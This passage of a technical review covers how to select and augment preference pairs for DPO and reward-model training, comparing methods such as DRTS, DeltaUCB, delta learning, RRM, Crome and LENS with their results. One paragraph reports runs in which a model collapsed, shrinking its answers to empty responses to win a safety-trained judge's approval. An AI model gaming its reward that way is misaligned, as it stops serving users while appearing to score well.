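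Suppose responses A, B and C have predicted scores of 2.0 ± 0.5, 0.5 ± 0.2 and 0.8 ± 1.5. A and B have the predicted scores that are furthest apart, but DeltaUCB picks A and C because A could be as good as 2.5 and C as bad as −0.7. That is a gap of 3.2, compared with 2.2 for A and B. DRTS draws scores at random, so its choice varies. A gets the highest draw 89 percent of the time, and DRTS then pairs it with B in 60 percent of those cases and with C in the other 40 percent. Both rules therefore collect some labels on responses whose quality is uncertain.

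For comparison, the team tested three older rules from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm compares options two at a time to find the best one. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome the ensemble predicts with the least certainty. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws scores twice and takes the highest-scoring response each time. MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response most likely to beat it. The team also tested DeltaQwen, which always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and treats the large model's answer as better.

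The team used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The policy gain in the table is the DPO model's average improvement on four benchmarks of mathematics (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general answer quality as judged by a language model (AlpacaEval 2). The reward-model gain is the improvement on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model ranks responses. The quality gap is the difference between the judge's average scores for preferred and rejected responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

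| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Quality gap | Policy gain with DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best response with worst | 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
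| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection in policy training. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good responses but paired them with each other, which left DPO little contrast to learn from. InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, older models, which were sometimes good and often bad, so the ensemble's predictions about them were uncertain.

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs, with at most one-sixth of the data. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset.

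Some of the numbers in the table overstate the gains from active selection, because the team tried several combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the ones that scored best on the benchmarks. Random selection has no such settings to tune. When the team repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average policy gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the random result. The reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's 0.278.

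The policy gain is also uneven across benchmarks, with AlpacaEval 2 accounting for about half of it. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average in the table falls to 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random pairs, and most of the remaining difference is on TruthfulQA. In the repeated runs, DRTS did no better than random pairs at following instructions. But the overall advantage held on three other prompt collections, where the two new rules gained 0.088 to 0.114 and random pairs gained 0.033 to 0.052.

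Changing the training method reduced the advantage much more than changing the prompts. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that train on the same kind of pairs with a different loss formula. The policy gains were:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

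The standard deviation between repeated SimPO runs was 0.015, so DRTS's lead with SimPO could be due to chance. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised the result with random pairs by 0.120, mostly on AlpacaEval 2, while switching from random pairs to DRTS under DPO raised it by 0.081. A team that already has labelled pairs might gain more from trying another loss than from a better selection rule. However, random pairs reached these results only with large datasets, so active selection still saved labels on a small budget.

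### Choosing among one policy's own samples

Oh and colleagues tested the rule Muldrew and colleagues proposed for DPO, based on response entropy and large implicit-reward margins. The policy being trained generated all the candidate responses. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

The labels came from machine judges, which were three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5. Among the reward models, DeBERTa is small and weak, Skywork is strong, and Beaver was trained for safety. The team measured how often the judge preferred the model's responses after DPO to its responses before DPO, and how the model's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

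Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, but in many of the 27 the difference was small compared with the variation between the three runs. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations that used a GPT-5 judge. The largest of these six differences was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where the win rate was 0.85 after random selection and 0.66 after active selection.

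Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time would be acceptable for most projects if it saved many human labels, but here it saved none.

The one apparent benefit was stability. Some runs collapsed, meaning that the model learned to score well with the judge but lost its general ability. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero within 500 steps, while the win rate rose above 0.70. An empty response can do no harm, which is probably why a judge trained for safety preferred it.

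On the harmlessness task, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. Active selection changed it by less than half a point with either judge. The results for random selection varied widely between runs, so accuracy probably collapsed in only one or two of the three runs with each judge.

Active selection did not protect against collapse on the other tasks. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both kinds of selection. With Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa, only active selection led to a collapse. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases under random selection and in three under active selection. With three runs per case, this is weak evidence that active selection prevents collapses. Checking response lengths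 and benchmark accuracy during training would be a precaution that takes far fewer resources.

### Why the results differ

The set of candidate responses is the best-supported explanation. Melikidze and colleagues reran DRTS with responses from smaller sets of models. The policy gain was 0.112 with all thirty models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.017 with only the fifteen largest. Nearly all of the fifteen largest models write good answers, so even the best and worst answers differ little in quality.

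An experiment with other models supports the same conclusion. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and treating the larger model's answer as preferred. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse than it was before. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, even though both were much better than the model could write itself.

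Samples from a single policy probably vary less in quality than answers from thirty models. If so, Oh and colleagues applied their rule to samples that varied little in quality. This is an inference, because neither team tried DRTS on one policy's samples or Muldrew's rule on the thirty models' answers.

The rule may also have been a poor one for this setting. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight responses per prompt from a Llama 3 8B policy and compared training on the pairs with the smallest implicit-reward margins, the pairs with the largest, and random pairs. The smallest margins gave the best policy and the largest gave the worst. Over three rounds of labelling and training, the policy kept improving with the smallest-margin pairs, while random pairs improved it at first and then made it worse. So active selection can beat random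 selection on one policy's samples, at least when a reward model supplies the labels.

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested prefers the pairs that did worst in this experiment. But Muldrew's rule was designed for the start of training, with very few labels, while Yang and colleagues started from a policy already trained with DPO on 10,000 pairs.

The large gaps that helped in one study and hurt in another are different quantities. DRTS uses a trained reward model's predictions about responses that actually differ in quality. The implicit-reward margin measures how far DPO has moved the policy's probabilities for two responses, and it is a poor guide to which one is better. It agreed with the label for only 63 percent of the pairs with the largest margin for each prompt, and for 55 percent of those with the smallest.

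The quality of the judge cannot explain much of the disagreement, because Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for active selection with either weak or strong judges. The judge can still affect the outcome in ways that its benchmark score does not predict. Melikidze and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model scored higher on RewardBench 2 than their chosen judge (0.839 versus 0.744), but policies trained on Skywork's labels were significantly worse.

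The choice of metric explains only part of the difference in results. Oh and colleagues measured general ability with tests of knowledge and common sense, and preference training may barely improve scores on those tests however the data is selected. But they also measured win rates, and Melikidze and colleagues had their largest gains on AlpacaEval 2, which is also a win rate.

Both teams used machine judges, so neither measured how much human work active selection saves. The judge in the thirty-model study agreed with human annotators 62.7 percent of the time on AlpacaEval data. People probably agree with each other more on pairs with a large quality gap, so DRTS could work at least as well with human labels. People would disagree more on near-ties, which may also take longer to judge. Yang and colleagues note that their cost estimates treat all labels as equally expensive. The one-sixth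 figure refers to the number of pairs and could be different for annotators' hours.

Both studies trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues think that active selection may help even less with larger models, but they did not test any.

### Good pairs without any labels

DeltaQwen, which takes its responses from Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, had the highest policy gain under DPO without anyone having to judge the responses. It uses delta learning, a method from Geng and colleagues, who argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write a better one than either.

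The first demonstration used a simple property, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training on pairs that ranked three headings above two, it wrote 81.1, making almost every word a heading. The model had learned to favor more headings and wrote far more than its training examples contained.

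A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter model with an average score of 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised the score to 63.4. Training the same starting model on its original data, which was built using much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, raised the score to 63.0.

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning can work in a simple classifier, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the true one. Let α be the cosine of this angle, so that a perfect model has α = 1. Training a student to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher to those of a weaker one moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. The useful part of this signal is

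(α_strong − α_weak) × (1 − α_student²)

With values of 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers and 0.8 for the student, the signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. For a student at 0.95, it falls to about 0.02. The difference between the teachers' vectors also includes their errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are almost always nearly unrelated to the student's own errors. The student improves as long as training stops before it picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

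Replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's did not improve this method's average score. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based ones for 80.5 percent of the pairs from the two small Qwen models. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels.

Given these results, much of the advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB under DPO may come from pairing a good response with a bad one, and little from the judge's label. Both rules are designed to select pairs in which one response is clearly better, and a reward model can usually predict which one that is. Training on the same pairs with the ensemble's predictions as labels would test this explanation directly. Until someone does this, a team that plans to use DPO should compare active selection with label-free pairing as well as with random pairs.

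When used to train reward models, however, DeltaQwen improved the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.100, while random pairs improved it by 0.278. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since all the responses come from the same two models. A reward model can probably fit nearly all of DeltaQwen's labels by learning to recognise which model wrote a response, which doesn't help it rank answers from other models.

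A policy needs less from the data than a reward model does. DPO only has to move the policy in a direction that improves its own answers, and the contrast between a strong and a weak model provides that direction. A reward model has to rank whatever responses it later receives, including pairs with small differences and unfamiliar mistakes. Random pairs from thirty models cover many of these cases, which may be why they are so hard to beat for training reward models. InfoMax's results also fit this explanation, since it produced some of the worst data for DPO but its reward-model gain of 0.297 was slightly above the random result.

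DeltaQwen's success also depends on DPO. It did worse than random pairs under IPO and SimPO. It is limited to subjects on which the larger model is reliably better than the smaller one, so a team cannot use model size to determine, for example, which of two condolence notes people prefer.

### Labels on responses the policy no longer writes

Active selection can improve a reward model without improving the policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies this in simulated control tasks, where the labels compare short stretches of behaviour. In a simple example, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. A rule based on ensemble disagreement mostly selected movements for labelling from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. These labels could make the reward model more accurate overall, but they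 did little to help the current policy improve.

Hu and colleagues' remedy was to draw comparisons at random from only the policy's latest attempts, usually the last ten. They also changed how the policy reused its past experience. On six movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks, the full method learned faster than two established methods that choose comparisons by ensemble disagreement. Performance declined when 20 or 50 percent of the comparisons came from the policy's whole history. A program labelled every comparison using the true reward, so the experiments do not show how human errors would affect the result.

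In the equivalent case for language models, a team would select comparisons from stored responses, train a reward model on the labels, and then use it to train a policy whose responses are quite different from the stored ones. For example, the reward model might be most uncertain about rambling answers, which the current policy no longer produces. Labeling those answers would make the reward model better at a distinction that no longer matters for training the policy.

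All the candidate responses in *Random Is Hard to Beat* came from the current policy, so query-policy misalignment cannot explain its negative result. Misalignment also did not prevent the gains in the thirty-model study, where no candidates came from the current policy. DPO does not use a separate reward model that has to generalise from the labelled responses to the policy's own responses.

### Data that suits only the model that selected it

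An acquisition rule selects pairs that are useful for a particular model at the time. Teams often keep labelled data longer than they keep the model, and the next model may have different weaknesses.

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) compared active selection with random selection, using three kinds of text classifier on four datasets. Each classifier selected its own training examples, and they then trained every classifier on every selection. Active selection beat random selection in 60.9 percent of cases when the same classifier selected the data and learned from it, but in only 37.5 percent when a different classifier learned from it. On movie reviews, for example, one neural network reached 67.2 percent accuracy with random examples, 67.0 percent with examples it had selected itself, and 65.1 percent with examples that a simpler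 classifier had selected.

Results were better for finding names of people and places in text, where selected data helped both the original model and the new one. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) later studied pretrained language models, the type developers now use, and found that transfer between them is generally reasonable but fails in some cases. Transfer worked better when the two models would have selected examples in a similar order.

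Neither study used preference data, but the thirty-model experiment also involved transfer between models. An ensemble built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model selected the pairs, and a Llama-based policy trained on them with DPO still made large gains. This is probably because a clear difference in quality is useful to almost any policy, while a rule based on the policy's own probabilities, like the one Oh and colleagues tested, depends much more on the model.

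Lowell and colleagues also describe a practical problem with choosing an acquisition rule, which a team has to do before it has the labels. At least one rule beat random selection in 75 percent of their classification settings, but the winning rule varied from one setting to the next. Checking the choice requires a random sample large enough to train a second model for comparison, which uses up some of the labels that active selection was supposed to save. A small test at the beginning is not enough, because a rule that was ahead early in the experiments sometimes fell behind later.

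## How to make new training pairs from labelled ones

Every transformed pair needs a label. Copying the original pair's label is correct only if people would have the same preference after the edit. Otherwise, the team needs a rule that determines the new label, such as that putting a wrong name into an answer makes it worse.

### Edits that keep the preference and edits that reverse it

Suppose people compared two answers, each containing a Python function for sorting a list. They preferred the answer whose function sorts every list to the one whose function crashes if the list contains a missing value. Both answers open with "Here is the solution". Deleting that phrase from both creates a new pair with the same functions, so the new pair can take the same label.

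Now suppose the clean-up script also strips the spaces at the start of each line. This would be harmless in ordinary prose, but Python uses indentation to structure a program, so the preferred function no longer runs. The one-line function still sorts most lists, so people would now choose it, and the copied label is wrong.

Whether an edit is safe also depends on how close the two responses' true scores were. If an edit changes each score by at most δ, the gap between them changes by at most 2δ, so the order is certain to stay the same only if the original gap was larger than 2δ. With δ = 0.3, a pair with a gap of 1 keeps its order, but a pair with a gap of 0.2 may lose it. The near-ties that some acquisition rules select are therefore the riskiest pairs to edit. Even when the order stays the same, the strength of the preference can change. If the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, the chance that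 people prefer the better response falls from 73 to 60 percent, but a copied label does not record this change.

### Swapping the order of the responses

The simplest transformation swaps the order of the two responses and reverses the label to match. For a reward model that scores each response separately, the original pair contributes −ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) to the training loss, where σ is the logistic function, A is the preferred response and B is the other. The swapped pair contributes the same term, so adding it only counts the pair twice. The same is true of DPO.

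A judge that reads both responses together can have a position bias. Training on each pair in both orders helps reduce it, because position then has no connection with the label. Suppose a judge gives A a 70 percent chance of being preferred when A comes first and 50 percent when A comes second. If m is A's margin over B without the bias, and a constant bias b raises the margin of whichever response comes first, then σ(m + b) = 0.7 and σ(m − b) = 0.5, which gives m = b ≈ 0.42. Without the bias, the judge would give A a 60 percent chance.

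Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, trained a judge of this kind and swapped the two responses in randomly chosen pairs, along with their labels. This removes the bias without adding any pairs, though they did not measure how much it helped.

### Inferring labels from a chain of preferences

If people prefer A to B and B to C, a team can add the pair A over C without asking anyone. In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues arranged comparisons between short recordings of simulated robots so that such chains would form. In the better of their two versions, people compare each new recording with the best one so far. When a new recording wins, it also ranks above everything that the previous best had beaten. This gives an average of two training pairs per label. Compared with labelling independent pairs, this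 version raised the average reward on movement tasks by 29 percent and the average success rate on object-handling tasks by 25 percent.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds a full ranking instead. People compare a new recording with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is clear. A hundred labels place about 47 recordings, which form 1,081 pairs, or about 11 per label. With 500 labels, robots trained this way succeeded 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent for the method of Hwang and colleagues. The drawback is less variety, since a hundred independent comparisons would cover 200 recordings instead of 47.

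Inferred labels are less reliable than the labels behind them. If each label is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, two labels are both right only 64 percent of the time. The inferred label can still be right when one of them is wrong. If all six orderings of A, B and C were equally likely before labelling, the inferred label is right 73 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a label from a person.

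This calculation treats errors as careless clicks that are equally likely on any pair. If people disagree because the responses are close in quality, it is safer to infer that A is preferred to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80 percent preference for A over B corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between their scores. If 80 percent also prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is 2.77, so 94 percent of people would prefer A to C.

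A wrong answer can cause more errors in a ranked list than in independent pairs. If the first answer about a new item in a 40-item list is wrong, later correct answers push the item towards the middle, so it ends up about ten places from its true position on average and about ten pairs are wrong. Choi and colleagues nevertheless found that their method tolerated random errors better than independent pairs did. On one task, it did better with 30 percent of the labels flipped than independent pairs did with none flipped.

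Transitivity can fail even when everyone labels honestly. Suppose three people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A team that infers A over C from the first two majorities therefore creates a wrong label. Both studies used simulated robots, so neither measured how often this happens with people's preferences between language model responses.

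### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Transformations can also correct misleading patterns in the labelled set. If the preferred response is longer in 80 percent of pairs, a reward model can predict 80 percent of the labels by picking the longer response, without using the prompt.

RRM, short for robust reward model, breaks this connection by recombining responses across prompts. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt has its own two responses and four borrowed from two other prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, 14 of them new, and the labels follow three rules:

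| Pair | Number per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses belong to the prompt | 1 | The original human label |
| One belongs and one is borrowed | 8 | The one that belongs is better |
| Both are borrowed | 6 | Tie |

For the question about South Africa's president, for example, the two borrowed pairs might be the Python functions and two condolence notes. "Jacob Zuma" lost the original comparison, but it beats the better Python function because it at least answers the question. A Python function and a condolence note tie, whichever is longer, because neither answers it.

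Suppose bold text appears in 60 percent of preferred responses and 20 percent of rejected ones. In the eight mixed pairs, the winners are the prompt's own two responses and the losers are borrowed responses. Half of the winners and half of the losers were originally preferred, so on average 40 percent of each group has bold text. Adding these eight pairs to the original pair shrinks the gap between winners and losers from 40 percentage points to about 4. The same happens with any feature that does not depend on the prompt, so the team does not have to identify the misleading features first.

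The experiment started with 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Many of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so the team took a random half of them and kept those where an ordinary reward model's prediction differed from the assigned label by at least 0.2. That left 2.4 million pairs in total. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5 to 65.6) and safety (78.5 to 83.9), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6.

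Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by misleading surface features. That could explain why reasoning did not improve, but not why it got worse. RRM also trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary model, so the comparison reflects both longer training and different data.

The team then used each reward model to label a policy's own responses for DPO. AlpacaEval 2 reports a win rate against GPT-4 and a second one that adjusts for response length:

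| Reward model that labelled the data | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1 | 33.5 | 2,416 |
| ODIN, which separates length from quality | 37.1 | 48.3 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3 | 52.5 | 1,723 |
| RRM without the tied pairs | 43.2 | 51.7 | 1,722 |

RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate by 19 points but the unadjusted rate by only 2, so its main benefit was that the policy wrote much shorter answers of about equal appeal. ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved most of the same improvement in the adjusted rate. The tied pairs made very little difference.

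The rules can also give wrong labels. RRM assumes that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, since a model wrote it for that prompt. This can be wrong when the prompt asks for something dangerous. If the rejected response gives instructions for making a weapon, a borrowed condolence note is clearly better, but the rule labels it as worse. The tie rule has a related problem because it ignores every quality that does not depend on the prompt. It labels two borrowed responses as tied even when one has correct grammar and the other is garbled, although people generally prefer correct grammar.

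### Changing one quality at a time

RRM's mixed pairs only train a model to tell an answer that fits the prompt from one that doesn't. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, creates pairs that differ in a specific quality. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites the weaker answer to improve one of them, or the stronger answer to make one worse, and changes as little else as possible. The instruction determines the label, so an improved answer is preferred to its original, and the original is preferred to a worsened version.

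A rewrite can still change surface features by accident. A more accurate answer may also be longer, for example, and the reward model could learn to favour length. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again under an unrelated prompt and labels them as a tie. For a score difference Δ, a tied pair contributes

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest when Δ is zero, so longer answers gain nothing from their length when neither answer fits the prompt. Training uses the original pairs and only those new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

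The paper compares Crome with ordinary training and RRM, all starting from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for judges that read both responses together and for reward models that score each response separately.

| Base model | How it reads responses | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Together | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Separately | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
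| Qwen2.5-7B | Together | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separately | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Together | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Separately | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Crome's advantage over RRM is largest on safety, where it scored 6 to 12 points higher in all six comparisons. On difficult chat questions, RRM did better in three of the six. Crome's rewrites probably help with safety because they can show the exact change that makes an answer harmful, which an off-topic response cannot.

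Some of Crome's gain comes from the knowledge of the model that writes the new answers. Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points in the first row when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, and by 2.6 points when the weaker Gemma-3-27B did.

The paper also tested other ways of making tied pairs. The simplest is to paraphrase an answer and label the two versions as equal, but a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, and the differences between the versions may not resemble those between real responses. A more careful method rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but keeps the rejected answer's style. This second method worked best on reWordBench, a test that rewords or reformats inputs without changing their meaning, while unrelated prompts worked best on RewardBench. Every kind of tied pair did better than the quality rewrites alone.

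A theoretical result in the paper suggests that the number of edited pairs needed grows slowly with the number of misleading features. Apart from a factor that depends on the important qualities, the main error term grows with √(log(k + ℓ)/m), where k is the number of important qualities, ℓ the number of misleading features and m the number of edited pairs. When k is small, going from 100 misleading features to 10,000 only doubles the number of pairs needed to keep this term constant. The proof assumes perfect edits that change one quality and no others, which a language model can only approximate.

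The problem remains substantial. When the model read both responses together, Crome's accuracy was about 20 percent lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was about 22 percent lower.

### Using edits to find unreliable pairs

Researchers can also use an edited response to test the reward model without adding it to the training set. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes surface features from the preferred response, checks how much the reward model's prediction changes, and gives the original pair less weight if the change is large. This isn't strictly augmentation, but like augmentation, it assumes that the edit doesn't change the quality of the response.

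A program makes the edits by fixed rules. For ordinary conversation, it removes headings, bold text, flattery and repeated summaries. For mathematics, it leaves equations and numbers alone, and for code, it mostly edits the surrounding explanation. It then discards any version whose word overlap with the original is below 55 percent for conversation, 75 percent for code or 85 percent for mathematics. Edited mathematics and code must also keep every number. These checks would miss some serious errors, such as a deleted "not", which can reverse the meaning of a long answer while leaving nearly all its words in place.

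If m is the score gap in the original pair and m′ the gap after an edit, the weight in the main experiments is

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average of |m − m′| over the edits, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the rejected response score higher. Suppose the original gap is 1.5. Removing the bold text reduces it to 1.1, and removing a repeated summary reduces it to 1.3. The average change is 0.3, so the pair gets a weight of 0.7. Every pair gets a weight of at least 0.1, so it keeps some influence.

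The team trained reward models on HelpSteer3 to compare DynaCF with ordinary Bradley-Terry training. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which contains pairs where style is misleading evidence of quality, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one only 0.1. The extra scoring added about 12 percent overhead to training.

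The timing of the weight calculation also made a large difference. Computing the weights once, before training, lowered overall RM-Bench accuracy from 69.0 to 66.4, while recomputing them throughout training raised it to 73.1. An untrained reward model has not yet learned to rely on surface features, so the way its scores change after the edits does little to show which pairs will cause problems later.

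Adding the edited responses as training pairs made the results worse. The average over three benchmarks was 74.9 with weighting alone, 74.4 when the edited pairs had a small influence on training, and 73.8 when they had a larger one. This may be because a faulty edit does more harm in training, where it can teach the model a wrong preference, than in a test, where it gives one pair the wrong weight. The comparison does not show how well the edited pairs would work without weighting.

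### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

All the edits so far produce text, and generating text can be slow and expensive. LENS, a method by Tao and colleagues, perturbs embeddings instead. A small network called a variational autoencoder compresses each response's embedding to 16 numbers and learns to reconstruct the original from them. LENS adds random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and converts them back into embeddings. It then pairs the new embeddings of preferred responses with those of rejected ones.

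The argument for copying the labels is a more detailed version of the 2δ condition. With high probability, and leaving out constants,

new gap ≥ old gap − σ√d − ε

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of compressed values and ε is the reconstruction error. The best noise level in the experiments was σ = 0.1, which gives σ√d = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Raising σ to 1 increases σ√d to 4, enough to reverse many more pairs.

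The experiments started with 1,000 labelled pairs. Each trained reward model picked the best of 16 responses to every test prompt, and a separate reward model from Skywork scored the chosen response. The table shows the average score on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses as the training set grew.

| Method | Original data | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
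| Newly written responses, labelled by a reward model | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Embeddings drawn from a normal distribution | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 |

Adding noise directly barely helped, so the gains came from the learned compression. With four times the data, the score was 1.96 at the best noise variance, 1.63 at a tenth of that variance, and 1.51 at a hundred times that variance. The smallest variance made the new pairs too similar to the old ones. Generating the data for the largest LENS set took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for writing new responses.

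Even with only 100 original pairs, fourfold augmentation with LENS raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. But LENS outputs embeddings, so its pairs can only train a reward model that takes embeddings as input. They can't be used for DPO, which needs the words to compute the policy's probabilities, and a person can't read them to check whether the labels are right.

### Making the label depend on a target score

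A preference label records which response won but not how good either one was. If a judge rates two responses 9 and 8 out of 10, DPO may still make the policy much less likely to write the second, even though it is nearly as good. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns every such pair into two. In one, the prompt includes an instruction to write a response with a score of 9, and the original label is kept. In the other, the target score is 8 and the label is reversed. In general, the response whose score is closer to the target wins. After training, the policy is always instructed to write a response with a score of 10.

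They tested this on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had already provided the scores. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 49.2 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 21.5 | 50.7 |
| DPO on both versions of every pair | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| DPO on both versions of half the pairs | 29.6 | 53.1 |

The last row has as many training examples as the original dataset, so the larger training set cannot explain the whole gain. The request for a high score cannot explain it either, because the Qwen model trained on the original pairs scored only 24.4 when given the same instruction. On six academic benchmarks, the gains over ordinary DPO were much smaller, averaging less than one point for most models, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse.

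The method uses scores that show how far apart the responses are, but people often provide only a preference. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen with ordinary DPO first, and used the resulting policy's implicit rewards as scores. Training the original Qwen model again on pairs with these scores gave a win rate of 32.6, slightly better than with GPT-4's scores. A team with only human preferences could try the same approach, although the labels in this test still came from GPT-4.

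### Why copies do not dilute errors

Suppose a team has 1,000 human-labelled pairs, 250 of which have the wrong label. It makes three reworded copies of every pair and gives each copy the original pair's label. The team now has 4,000 pairs, 1,000 of them mislabelled, so the error rate is still 25 percent.

New human judgments, unlike copied labels, can reduce the error rate. If three people judge every pair, and each is independently right 75 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. The team would then have about 156 errors in its 1,000 pairs, but would need 2,000 more labels. Three copies of one person's label always agree with the original, so a majority vote among them corrects no errors. A team that treats its 4,000 pairs as independent evidence will also underestimate its uncertainty, because the apparent standard error is half the real one.

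Labels that come from a rule can make a dataset look cleaner than it is. In RRM's mixed pairs, the prompt's own response always wins, whether or not the annotator preferred it, so a wrong human label does no harm there. If the team added all eight mixed pairs for each of the 1,000 prompts, it would have 9,000 pairs and still only 250 errors, less than 3 percent. But the new pairs only show that an answer should fit its prompt. One in four of the annotators' labels for which of two relevant answers is better would still be wrong. Transforming the pairs cannot correct those errors, but relabelling, filtering or new human judgments can.

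### Surface features, real preferences and missing mistakes

Transformation is most useful against features that happen to be common in preferred responses, such as length, formatting and stock phrases. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 percent of the preferred responses in their training data. They then added the phrase at random to new responses and had each reward model pick the best. The ordinary model picked responses with the phrase more often than RRM did.

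The team knew that the phrase had nothing to do with quality, but length and formatting are harder to judge. People sometimes prefer a numbered list because it makes instructions easier to follow, and labelling the versions with and without the list as equal would remove that preference from the data. Before using such an edit, the team can show people a small sample of edited pairs and check whether they agree with the new labels.

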